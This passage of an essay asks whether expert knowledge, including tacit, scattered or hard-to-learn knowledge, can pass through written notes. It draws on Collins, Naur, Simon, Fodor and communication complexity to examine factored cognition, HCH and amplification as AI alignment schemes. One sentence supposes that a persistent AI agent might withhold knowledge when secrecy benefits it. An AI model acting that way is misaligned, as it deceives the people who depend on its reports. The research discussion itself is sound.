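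The experiment is simple to describe. The physicist hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it ring, and times how quickly the ringing fades. A slower fade means a higher quality factor, or Q. But the crystal also loses energy to the thread, the clamp and any remaining air, so almost every mistake makes the measured Q too low.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a group at Glasgow University finally measured a high Q in sapphire. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and then a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. They got no high reading on either visit. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it. When they wrote to him about their poor results, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal wasn't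 as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had watched him work. He returned with another crystal in June 1999, and after a week they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians there.

Much of Checkhov's contribution was patience. After several runs with the same low result, the Glasgow group would have accepted it as the crystal's Q, but he kept making tiny adjustments for days. He had time for more runs because he pumped air out of the chamber for only about half as long as they did and saved the best vacuum for a final measurement. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He used fine Chinese silk instead of the Glasgow group's steel piano wire, and greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose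 or behind his ear. The group adopted the ear method but found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

A competent physicist could follow nearly all of that from a written account, and some of it was already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and they included a drawing of a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the drawing for a rough sketch. The Glasgow group learned which details needed care only by seeing how much care Checkhov took over them.

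The amount of grease was harder to convey. A Glasgow physicist judged it from the band that a greased thread left on the crystal, and could say only that there was a feel for what was enough. In the run that Collins watched, the physicist thought there was slightly too little grease, and the Q came out slightly low. So some of what the group had been missing was hard to put into words, but only a small part of it.

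Collins suggested that scientists report in their papers how many months and runs their first success took, and how many runs they still need now. The Glasgow group might then have known to persist. An Australian group briefly reported its own high reading in July 1999, with a tungsten wire, so working alongside the Russians was not the only way to get one.

### Three reasons for leaving things unsaid

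In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why people don't state it.

Any piece of relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unsaid because of how people relate to one another. People keep secrets, run out of space in the article, assume that everybody knows, or fail to notice that a habit matters. Almost everything in the laser and sapphire stories is of this kind. More time and better questions would bring most of it out, though the questioner has to know enough to ask them. The best questions often come from watching, because an observer notices things that the expert has stopped noticing. Copying the expert's brain would also transfer this knowledge, but that would be far more than is needed.

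Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the workings of the body and brain. Cycling is the standard example. Polanyi worked out a rule for staying upright that relates the sharpness of the rider's turn to the bicycle's lean and the square of its speed. The rule is correct, but a beginner can't calculate fast enough to use it. Collins argued that a person could ride by following such a rule if everything happened slowly enough or our brains ran fast enough. A longer explanation therefore doesn't help, but practice does. A physical copy of the cyclist's body and brain could ride at once, and an engineer can program the rule into a machine that is fast enough to use it.

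Collins places collective tacit knowledge in society itself and regards individuals as parasites that feed on it, according to Taber's (2013) review of the book. People get this knowledge by living among others who have it. For example, a cyclist in traffic needs balance but also has to know when a driver's glance means "go ahead", which differs from city to city and changes over time. No set of questions would capture all of this knowledge, because people are always working out what to do in situations their customs don't yet cover. A copy of an experienced cyclist would manage well today, but its knowledge would gradually go out of date if it were kept off the roads.

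According to Taber, collective tacit knowledge also includes the laboratory skills that scientists struggle to pass on without exchanging staff. That is hard to reconcile with Collins's own account of the sapphire work, where he wrote that the Moscow and Glasgow groups already shared a broad language of science and that the deepest sort of tacit knowledge played no major part.

Collins thought machines lacked collective knowledge because they don't take part in society. In 2001 he wrote that people can pass on some abilities, such as forming acceptable phrases in their native language, only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now form acceptable phrases after training on text, though no one wrote out the rules for them. That training may be a kind of imitation, but it is not much like growing up among other people. A fresh copy of a language model therefore starts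 with a good deal of collective knowledge, but it has no access to customs that people developed after its training or that a small group never wrote about.

### Running a sugar factory without being able to explain it

In the laser and sapphire stories, people had left something unsaid. Psychologists have also tested whether people can learn to run a system without being able to say what they have learned. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had participants manage a simulated sugar factory with a production target of 9,000 tons. On each turn, participants chose the number of workers and then saw how much sugar the factory produced.

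The simulation followed a short equation, which the participants did not see:

P_t = 2W_t − P_(t−1)

Here W_t is the number of workers in hundreds, P_t is the new output in thousands of tons, and P_(t−1) is the previous output. If the last output was 6,000 tons and the participant hires 800 workers, the factory makes 10,000 tons, and hiring 800 again brings output back to 6,000. On about two thirds of turns, the program also moved the result up or down by 1,000 tons, which made the pattern harder to spot.

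With practice, participants controlled the factory better but did no better at answering questions about it. When Berry and Broadbent explained how to control it, people's answers improved, but their control improved only if they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked. Participants who were better at running the factory tended to be worse at answering the questions. These results look very bad for a scheme that works by asking questions and passing on the answers.

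Berry later helped to weaken the last of them. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, pointed out that the questions asked what the factory would do in a particular situation. A manager who keeps the factory near the target sees fewer of the 144 combinations of previous output and new workforce than one whose output varies widely. In their first experiment, with 38 students, those who had met more combinations by the second round tended to hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answer more questions correctly (0.37). The good managers might have answered fewer questions correctly because they had not met the situations in them.

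The explanation doesn't cover everything. In a second experiment, students whose target kept changing saw more combinations than students with a fixed target, but answered fewer questions correctly (about 8 out of 24, compared with nearly 10). Buchner and colleagues thought these students had seen too many combinations to remember. They also say their argument doesn't apply to other evidence of a gap between what people can do and what they can explain.

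Their simulations raise a more basic doubt about what the participants had learned. A program that hired 900 workers every turn was on target in about 10 of 30 turns on average. The students in the first experiment managed about nine in their second round. A participant could therefore match a typical student by following a rule that can be stated in a few words, which the questionnaire would not have detected.

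Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed the sugar factory studies and found little evidence that skill is strongly separate from what people can report. In later experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that much depended on how obvious the link was between a decision and its effect. Dienes and Berry (1997), however, maintained that people can learn to control complex systems without being able to freely describe to others how to make the decisions.

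Both positions can be right, because an open request for an explanation is only one way of asking. An operator who can't describe her method or predict what 400 workers would produce after an output of 3,000 can still say how many workers she would hire right now. That is often the answer needed, and a question tree could make good use of her answers as long as she was available to give them.

### A program without its programmers

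Software offers a closer parallel to a long project, because the people who build a program usually leave behind its complete text and many documents. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, thought a new team would still lack the most important thing. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group, A, that had written a good compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group, B, set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. B had the annotated program text, a lot of written discussion of the design, and access to A for advice.

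B sent its plans to A for review. In several major cases, B had overlooked facilities the compiler already had and had planned patches that would have ruined its simplicity. A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without any help from A. After about ten years, someone from A learned that many kinds of additions had made the original structure useless, though it was still visible.

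Naur concluded that programmers mainly produce a "theory", by which he meant, following Ryle, the knowledge that lets a person do something well, explain it and answer questions about it. Someone with the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of the program deals with, justify why it is written as it is, and see how best to change the program to meet a new demand. Making a good change depends on noticing that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could write down criteria for this resemblance, any more than for the resemblance between two faces. He called a program "dead" once its team had broken up, even if it was still running. He held that a new team could not recover the theory from the documents alone, and advised such a team to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh.

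His stories don't support a conclusion that strong. They come from his own experience and that of people he knew, with no comparison group. And A's documents had discussed at length the facilities that B overlooked, so A had stated that knowledge, but B had failed to find it or to see how it applied. When A's members saw a bad plan, they could explain a better one. They seem to have been able to state any particular thing that B needed, but they couldn't write in advance a guide to every change that anyone might want.

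Naur's other example shows the same pattern. The programmers who installed a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories had worked on it full time for years. They found faults using the annotated code and what they already knew, and could not imagine any further document that would help them. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance on using it, but they regularly ran into problems that the installers solved easily. A tree made of fresh copies is in the position of the customers' programmers, except that it has no installers to consult.

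### What an artificial agent would leave unsaid

Much of Collins's relational knowledge goes unsaid only by accident, and a well-designed artificial learner that persisted over time could record most of it. It could log every run, including the failures, so others could look up details such as how long the vacuum pump was kept on, which physicists had to travel to Moscow to learn. It could also answer questions from thousands of workers without losing a year to lecture invitations, as one of the laser's inventors did. But it might still withhold knowledge if it had something to gain from secrecy.

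The agent's equivalent of somatic knowledge would be at the centre of its world model. Byrnes's salesperson, with thousands of habits that are hard to describe, has this kind of knowledge, and so does an agent that has learned such habits by trial and error. The agent's habits exist as settings in a network, and it uses them by running the network, much as a cyclist balances by riding. A person can't copy this knowledge into another body, but the agent's could be copied to another machine without anyone putting it into words. Researchers might also be able to extract parts of it directly from the network. But neither method works by passing messages between workers.

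Fresh copies would have the agent's collective knowledge only up to the moment of copying. The agent itself would have to keep dealing with people to stay up to date with their customs.

Knowledge that no one can state may still show up in judgements about particular cases. The planner may be unable to explain her feel for the council but still be able to say that it will reject a particular proposal. A thousand such verdicts could be enough to train a model to predict the council, without anyone describing how she does it. So being unable to state the knowledge is a weaker obstacle than the second premise requires, provided that someone who has the knowledge gives the verdicts. A tree of copies made three years earlier doesn't meet that condition, because none of the copies has the knowledge.

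## Knowledge whose relevance cannot be known in advance

The programmers who wrote Naur's compiler could explain the right fact as soon as they saw a bad plan, but they hadn't known beforehand which facts the new team would need. A transport planner could be in the same position even if she could put everything she knew into words. Suppose she learned last year that the floor of one bus depot is too weak for electric buses. The weak floor doesn't matter for most questions about the city's transport, but it could ruin a proposal to electrify that depot's routes. A worker estimating the proposal's cost won't hear about the floor unless the planner thinks to mention it or the worker thinks to ask.

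How much harm this does depends on how often a fact matters somewhere other than the obvious place.

### When the parts of a problem stay apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explains when people can study a complicated system in pieces. He calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period depends on them only through aggregates, such as an average.

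His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his illustrative figures, heat flows at a rate of 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room but only 1 or 2 through a room's wall. After a few hours, each room has settled at its own temperature, and after a few days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer in each is enough to predict what happens next.

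A question tree works well under the same condition. In the comparison of the tram with the bus lanes, cost and passenger numbers looked like separate questions, but both depend on the tram's route. The worker on costs might assume a route that avoids an expensive tunnel but misses the hospital, while the worker on passengers assumes that the tram stops at the hospital. Each estimate would be reasonable by itself, but the two would be for different routes.

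Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought such systems were common in nature because complex things that form from stable units have time to form. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of about 1,000 parts and keep stopping to answer the telephone. One builds in stable units of ten parts, so he loses only the unit in his hands when he stops. The other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down, and he can take thousands of times as long to complete one.

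This may not apply to a persistent learner's world model. Nobody stops building the model partway through or hands it to someone else, so the learner could do well without storing its knowledge in units that work on their own. It might still store knowledge that way, since people learn many subjects fairly separately.

Simon also wrote that when people arrange knowledge as an outline, they lose the detailed links between small items in different parts. An outline has room only for the relations among the main parts and the relations inside each part. For example, the strength of the depot floor belongs under "buildings" and the weight of an electric bus belongs under "vehicles", so the outline has no place for the link between them. A question tree has much the same shape as an outline.

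The person dividing a task can sometimes plan for the links between its parts. Simon noted that consumption is strongly connected to most other parts of an economy, so anyone who divides the economy into sectors has to treat it specially. For the same reason, every worker in a question tree could receive the overall budget. This helps with a few things that everybody knows are important, but not with thousands of facts that each matter once.

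Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, thought Simon was "a little optimistic" about the links between parts. The links have nonlinear effects, so a weak link can have a large effect that is hard to predict. For example, the depot floor, which makes no difference to a fleet of diesel buses, stops an electric fleet altogether.

### Beliefs that may depend on anything

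The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to think that forming beliefs does not divide up this neatly. His book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) distinguishes specialised mental systems, or modules, from the general systems people use to reason and plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of a module, and the important one here is informational encapsulation. A module works from its own limited information and has no access to the rest of what the person knows. This is why two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. A module would make an excellent worker in a question tree because it needs so little context.

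Fodor argued that people don't settle what to believe in this way. Taking science as his model, he described belief formation as isotropic, meaning any fact a person knows may turn out to bear on any other. In principle, he said, botany constrains astronomy, if only somebody could think of a way to connect them. He also called belief formation Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the whole body of beliefs. For example, a scientist may prefer the theory that makes her beliefs simpler overall, or the one that requires fewer changes to what she already accepts.

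If belief formation is isotropic, nobody can safely leave a fact out of a worker's context just because it belongs to another subject. If belief formation is also Quinean, a worker might read every fact directly relevant to a belief and still be unable to judge that belief.

A tree of workers can still assess some properties of the whole. The total of a budget depends on every line, but workers can add it up without any of them reading the whole budget. They might be able to measure a theory's simplicity similarly, by counting its assumptions in each area. It is harder for them to find out how much a new belief would upset the old ones, because three or more beliefs can conflict together even when no two of them do.

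Fodor's claim is also about what could be relevant in principle, and nobody has time to compare every belief with every other. Peter Carruthers and Dan Sperber, among others, argue that specialised mechanisms do much more of our thinking than Fodor allowed. A tree doesn't have to make every comparison either, but it does have to match the planner, who remembers the depot floor when somebody says "electric buses" without checking everything else she knows.

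Fodor's claim and Simon's "empty world hypothesis" could both be right, though they sound like opposites. Simon's hypothesis is that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all the possible interactions. Any one proposal may depend on only a few of the planner's facts, even though nobody can say beforehand which ones.

### The colleague who has left the meeting

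In 2020, Byrnes used this difficulty to argue against factored cognition in a comment on an essay by Rafael Harth, who was beginning a series on the subject. Byrnes thinks of a person's understanding as a vast number of small routines running in parallel. Each acts only when a certain pattern appears. In chess, one routine recognises positions where the queen may need protection, and another recognises positions where a pawn move is worth considering. Imagining the pawn move brings a new position to mind, which sets off further routines.

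This is how people manage with rules that aren't quite true. "Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac" is a useful rule with many exceptions. A programmer can rely on it because other routines are ready to interrupt. One is triggered by file paths, which differ between the two systems, another by code for windows and buttons, and another by calls to a system library. The programmer doesn't have to list the exceptions in advance, since each comes to mind when it becomes relevant.

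Byrnes compared this to a person who sits quietly in a team meeting until somebody proposes an idea that she tried last week without success, and then speaks up. In factored cognition, she would present a report at the start of the meeting and leave before anyone proposed the idea. Byrnes doubted that people could figure much out under that constraint.

Last week's failed attempt is a bigger problem for a tree of copies than the file paths are. Every copy of an experienced programmer already knows that file paths differ across operating systems, so whichever copy writes the path can notice the problem, as long as someone has told it that the program must also run on a Mac. But no fresh copy knows about the failed attempt, because the programmer learned of it later. Byrnes's argument is therefore much stronger for what someone has learned recently than for general expertise.

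Harth's essay argued that a subproblem is good if the part of its solution that matters for the whole problem is short. An hour of thought about a chess position produces many insights that nobody can summarise briefly, but an hour spent on whether to move a bishop to a particular square may produce only the verdict that the move is terrible. Someone else can easily use this verdict because it leaves out all the complexity behind it, but it also leaves out the circumstances in which it would stop being true. If the move is terrible only because of an enemy knight, and another worker later finds a way to lure the knight away, the verdict would give no one a reason to reconsider the bishop move.

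Harth told Byrnes that he had reached similar conclusions by a different route, but asked him not to dismiss the whole idea, since a problem with it may have a solution. Byrnes, who had called himself only "cautiously pessimistic", agreed that factored cognition might work and was worth trying.

Harth ended the series by conjecturing that ordinary thinking, including coming to understand a problem, is itself a form of factored cognition. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in their head usually starts with an easier problem, 10 times 17, then works out 2 times 17 and adds the two. Someone choosing a present for a friend wonders what the friend's hobbies are. If a single thinker already works through subquestions, a tree can't be worse merely because it uses them too.

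Harth then asked what separates a person who has one hour at the top of a tree from a person who thinks alone for a hundred years. One difference is how often they can switch between asking and answering. In his simple model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so t answers multiply it by (1 + c)^t. With invented figures, a worker who gains 10% from each of 50 excellent answers multiplies her understanding by about 117, while a lone thinker who gains only 0.01% from each of 100,000 poor answers multiplies hers by about 22,000. This result depends heavily on the assumption that gains compound. Harth supported that assumption with everyday examples in which understanding a problem led someone to ask a better question.

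The other difference is that workers must put everything they pass on into text. A worker may discover something that matters more to the overall problem than to her own subquestion, and leave it out because nobody asked for it. In an example from his own work, Harth said he believed that one of the central ideas of the series had begun as a footnote. So a worker may have trouble knowing what to report upwards as well as what to ask for.

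Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent. He did not extend this conclusion to debate between AI systems, where a debater who already understands the problem chooses how to split it.

### One note for a thousand possible questions

Computer scientists have measured the cost of not knowing what a reader will need. In the index problem, Alice holds a string of n bits, each a 0 or a 1, and Bob holds a number i between 1 and n. Alice doesn't know i. She sends Bob one message, and he has to name the i-th bit. Suppose that each bit is an independent toss of a fair coin, and that Bob may be wrong with probability at most d, whichever bit he needs. Then the message must contain at least

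(1 − H(d)) × n bits,

where H(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d). H(d) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about an event with probability d. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin.

Suppose the planner knows 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, and a later worker will need one of them. If the worker may be wrong 10% of the time, the planner's note needs at least 1,000 × (1 − H(0.1)) bits, or about 531, where H is the binary entropy function and H(0.1) is about 0.469. If the planner knew which fact the worker would need, she could send one bit. If the worker could ask her, 11 bits would be enough, with ten to specify the fact and one for the reply. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), point out that the problem becomes trivial once the worker can tell the planner which fact is needed.

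The gap widens as the planner learns more. With a million facts, the note needs about 531,000 bits, while a question and its answer take 21. The bound applies even to quantum messages. *One-way communication complexity and the Neciporuk lower bound on formula size* notes that an ordinary two-step exchange can be exponentially shorter than a one-way quantum message.

*Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) contains a short proof for an error of one third, and the same steps work for any d below one half:

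1. Alice writes the message before anyone tells her i, so one message has to serve for every possible i.
2. Before reading it, Bob is completely uncertain about each bit, which counts as one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards he can guess any of them with error at most d. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, he then has at most H(d) of uncertainty left about it. The message has therefore given him at least 1 − H(d) bits of information about each one.
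3. The coin tosses are independent, so knowing some of them tells Bob nothing about the others. The information he has received about all n must come to at least n times that amount.
4. A message of a given length cannot carry more information than its length in bits.

The planner could meet the 10% limit by picking 800 of the facts at random, copying them out and letting the worker guess the rest, getting half of those right. That takes 800 bits even if the two have agreed beforehand how to pick the facts. More efficient codes can come close to 531 bits, but no code can use fewer.

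A summary can be much shorter if the worker only needs it to be slightly better than guessing. *Unbounded-error One-way Classical and Quantum Communication Complexity* (2007) proves that ten bits are enough for a reader to do better than a coin toss on any one of 1,000 facts. But the bound limits the reader to about 56% accuracy. For example, the planner could sort her facts into ten groups of a hundred and report whether most of the answers in each group are yes. A worker who always went with the majority would be right about 54% of the time. This summary describes the groups correctly but is almost useless for a question about one depot.

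A shared background can help copies of the same person agree on an efficient code, but they still have to send each other any facts that the background gives them no way to predict. Similarly, *Unit Interval Selection in Random Order Streams* (2026) states that the bound holds on average over random strings even if Alice and Bob share as many random bits as they like before they start.

### How expert knowledge differs from coin tosses

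Much of the planner's real knowledge follows patterns, unlike the results of a thousand coin tosses. Simon, for example, could describe a square of 64 letters completely in 35 symbols because it was made from a few repeating blocks. If most of what the planner knows follows from a few principles, she can pass on the principles and let the workers derive the rest.

But Byrnes's argument is about the exceptions. Suppose that a rule gives the right answer for 95% of the 1,000 facts and that the exceptions fall unpredictably. A worker who knows only the rule is already within the 10% error limit without a note, but gets every exception wrong. By the same proof, reducing the error to 1% requires a note of about 206 bits. This is less than half of 531, but it still grows in proportion to the number of facts.

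The planner can also predict some of what people will ask. If 90% of questions concern the same 50 facts, she can copy out those 50 and leave the worker to guess at the rest. With this 50-bit note, the worker is right 95% of the time on average. The bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the reader must do well on every item, including the rare ones. Handover notes at work rely on the same regularity and are often good enough. They are least useful when something unusual happens, which may be when people most need an expert.

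The amounts are also small. A thousand bits take up as much storage as 125 letters, so Alice could easily send the whole string. The length the theorem requires of a one-way note is a problem only when the holder knows a great deal and the reader can take in very little. This was the case in Ought's experiments that limited a workspace to 400 characters, but it is not the case for a model that can read several books at once.

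### Asking the person who knows

Letting workers go back with questions to whoever has the knowledge would take much less communication than a complete note, but the workers would need to know what to ask. Bob's 11-bit exchange depends on his knowing i, whereas the worker who estimates the cost of electric buses doesn't know that there is anything to ask about the depot floor.

In *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes*, Ashwin Nayak considered a similar problem in privacy, where a reader may question the owner of a database but must not reveal which item she wants. Her questions then can't depend on the item, so the full bound of (1 − H(d))n applies again. The worker isn't trying to hide anything, but also can't make a question depend on a need that nobody has noticed.

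The worker can, however, describe the proposal and ask the planner whether she sees a problem. The effort then depends on the length of the description instead of the amount she knows. If the proposal fits on a page, this takes much less effort than conveying everything she knows. Naur's original programmers caught the mistakes in the new team's plans this way.

This requires the planner to be available and to have time for every proposal. If a worker inside the tree acquired the knowledge, that worker also has to remain. The stronger version of HCH allows for this. As Harth describes it, each worker keeps a list of the helpers she has used, can return to any of them, and can refer one helper to another. Harth thought this dealt with the missing context but did little about the other problems he had found. A helper who answers questions for months also builds up a long memory, so her work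 is no longer the short, separate piece that amplification was meant to rely on.

### Storing everything and looking it up

Another approach is to keep all the material in one place and give workers pointers to it. A pointer is a short label for a stored text. A worker can open it or pass it on unread, so even a worker with a very small context can pass on an entire library. Mosaic automatically exported anything a participant put in square brackets so that others could use it.

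Workers still have to decide what to open. In some early internal experiments, Ought asked participants not to open too many pointers, because opening everything would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Someone pricing electric buses would have little reason to open a pointer labelled "Depot survey, 2025". A keyword search may also miss it if the survey gives a load limit for the floor but never mentions buses. Recursive language models automate the lookup by searching a long text with code and calling fresh copies of themselves on the passages they find, but they still have to identify what is relevant.

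Reading a shared notebook is similarly demanding, and Relay's notes sometimes took a whole turn to read. One of Harth's commenters pointed out that a worker who writes down everything she has figured out for the next worker is still dividing up the problem, though probably inefficiently. He suggested judging a decomposition by the total time and effort it takes, including writing the inputs and repeating work. By that standard, a notebook may make sense when few people use it and they stay for a long time, but may be a poor choice when thousands each read it once.

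Ought also considered letting workers in the tree decide who works on what, by giving them questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" A worker could decide who sees the depot survey in the same way, but would have to realise that the survey matters to a question about buses.

### Telling everyone at once

Broadcasting avoids that decision, since nobody has to predict which fact will matter, and it comes closest to the meeting that Byrnes had in mind. Suppose the planner has written down her 1,000 facts and each of 1,000 workers keeps one of them. Every worker sees each step of the plan and checks whether their fact affects it. The worker who holds the fact about the depot floor says nothing about timetables or ticket machines, but objects as soon as somebody proposes keeping electric buses at the depot.

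A plan with 200 steps would require 200,000 checks. If each took a person one minute, the checks would take over 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Copies of a language model could do them in parallel and much faster, so the time required, which made this absurd for Ought's volunteers, does not rule it out for an AI system.

The replies are harder to manage. Simon observed that a person can address an audience of any size but can carry on only one conversation at a time. If 1% of the workers wrongly think their fact matters, each step produces roughly ten useless objections along with the good one. More workers could sort the objections, but those workers would need enough context to tell a weak floor from a minor inconvenience.

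The message also has to include the detail that prompts the objection. If a step reads "run the new fleet from the northern depots" and doesn't mention that the buses are electric, the worker who knows about the floor has no reason to object. The planner would have noticed the problem because she remembers the earlier decision to buy electric buses. Sending the whole plan every time would solve this, but the workers would no longer have narrow contexts.

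Facts that matter only in combination are the most difficult case. The floor might be strong enough for most electric buses but not for the heavier model the city has ordered, and this might be a problem only if the buses charge there overnight with a full load of batteries. Three workers could each hold one of these facts and correctly report that it causes no problem by itself. Checking every pair among 1,000 facts takes 499,500 comparisons, and checking every group of three takes about 166 million. A tree could reduce the number of checks by grouping facts that seem related, if somebody knew which ones to group. The planner remembers all three facts, so one can remind her of another.

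## Notes that a newcomer cannot use without learning

Anyone can use the fact about the depot floor once somebody has mentioned it. Other notes are useless to a reader who hasn't studied the subject. Suppose a worker who has never studied soil mechanics receives a full report on how the clay under a new tram line will settle. Most of its sentences explain one unfamiliar term using another. The worker has the right document and can read it in an afternoon, but would need months of study to use it.

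This is the third obstacle behind the second premise, that knowledge can't pass through workers' messages.

### Ramanujan and the street of houses

Christiano claimed that HCH might "epistemically dominate" other reasoners, which roughly means that it would come to know whatever they know. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu (2019) wondered whether this could hold for an AI theorem prover that reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for answers that seemed to come from nowhere.

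In one story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved all such problems. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had only needed to ask himself which one.

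Zhu accepted that people can check Ramanujan's results by reasoning in explicit steps, since mathematicians have confirmed most of them. But he saw no reason to think that workers who put every step into words could reproduce the intuitions that led to those results.

A reply to Zhu's question argued that people exaggerate the flashes of insight, and that this puzzle reduces to a standard problem. The working is short:

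1. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2.
2. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.
3. This has the form a² − 2b² = 1, a case of what mathematicians call Pell's equation. The continued fraction for √2 produces its solutions as fractions a/b, namely 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The last of these gives n = 288 and x = 204.

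The person who replied thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions almost instantly. Ramanujan had worked with continued fractions for years. He is supposed to have noticed on the spot, in a hospital bed, that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways. But according to the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, Ramanujan had written this down before he came to Cambridge.

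If that is right, Ramanujan's gift came largely from long study, which makes him a good example of the third obstacle. Most people who remember school algebra can follow the three steps in a few minutes. Few would have thought of the second one, because there is no obvious reason to multiply by 8 unless you already know what Pell's equation looks like. Copies of a bright beginner, unlike copies of Ramanujan, would lack that knowledge, and reading the three lines might leave them no better prepared for the next puzzle.

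Christiano replied that HCH may use an intuition just because it works. The person at the top can ask an ordinary subquestion about how often the theorem prover's past claims were true, and trust its new claims accordingly. HCH needs to do more only when the same intuition also supports claims that nobody can test. He added that HCH has to learn what facts the prover knows, which is less than fully understanding what it does.

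That seems a sensible way to use Ramanujan, but it keeps him in the system. A tree that is supposed to replace him can't consult his track record on a problem he has never seen. Another commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how the prover reasons and then reason the same way. Christiano had assumed that HCH could dominate a computation using some fixed multiple of the resources it would need to simulate it. The commenter thought the resources needed to analyze a tangled algorithm might grow much faster than those needed to simulate it, since the workers might first have to develop new theory to explain why it succeeds.

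### A day to invent a training method

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put a more demanding case to Christiano in 2018. He imagined copies of an agent that knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy is clever enough to learn algebra in a day, but it stops for good when the day ends. He asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes in every direction without computing the enormous table of those changes.

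Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. A note can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but he doubted that any note could explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He also thought that, even if a suitable metaphor existed, a person who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

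Yudkowsky ruled out in advance an answer in which the copies follow rules for writing and erasing symbols. Enough copies could run any program this way, including one that learns calculus. He compared this to John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following a rulebook. The copies' good intentions would have no influence on what the program did with its mathematics, because none of them could tell whether it was doing good or harm. A tree that succeeded this way would no longer offer the safety that came from building it out of trustworthy people.

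Christiano replied that he hoped to combine weak agents in ways that made them more capable without introducing dangerous optimization, and that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought the disagreement about whether the copies could do the work came from different intuitions about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. He thought amplification could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing this method. He agreed that amplification can't do better than a person with unlimited time to think, but expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

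Ought's experiments were also meant to test factored cognition, but they didn't test the case where a newcomer has to learn a subject before they can use the notes. The Relay players already knew how to program, and the album judges already knew how to read a review, so nobody had to learn a new subject before their turn ended.

Yudkowsky also conceded that a civilization of long-lived Christianos would somewhat reduce the difficulty. Training ruled that out, because people who each worked for a month could not supply enough examples for a model to learn from. His objection therefore concerns workers who stop after a day.

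### Why writing more notes might not help

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar complaint about language models in a June 2025 post, calling their lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He described a saxophone lesson in which the teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes detailed notes about what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play from them, and is sent away when she makes a mistake too. Patel thought no student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

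This is Relay with an instrument, but it's not a pure case of notes that the reader can't understand. Much of what the students lack is control of their lips and fingers, which Collins calls somatic knowledge, and they would lack it even if they understood every word. Their background also matters, since professional clarinettists could probably get quite a lot out of the same notes.

Byrnes used mathematics instead, which people can write down completely. In March 2026, in the discussion of his post on continual learning, he argued roughly as follows:

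1. The concepts of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, depend on one another in layers. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding how to multiply by a matrix. A typical sentence in a textbook connects two such concepts, so it means nothing to a reader who knows neither.
2. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To produce each one, it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If the model has to work out matrices before it can start on eigenvectors, it may run out of layers.
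3. The model can write down whatever it has worked out so far. But its weights haven't changed, so it comes to the notes and the textbook "with fresh eyes" at the next token. Byrnes regards the notes as a few more pages of textbook.
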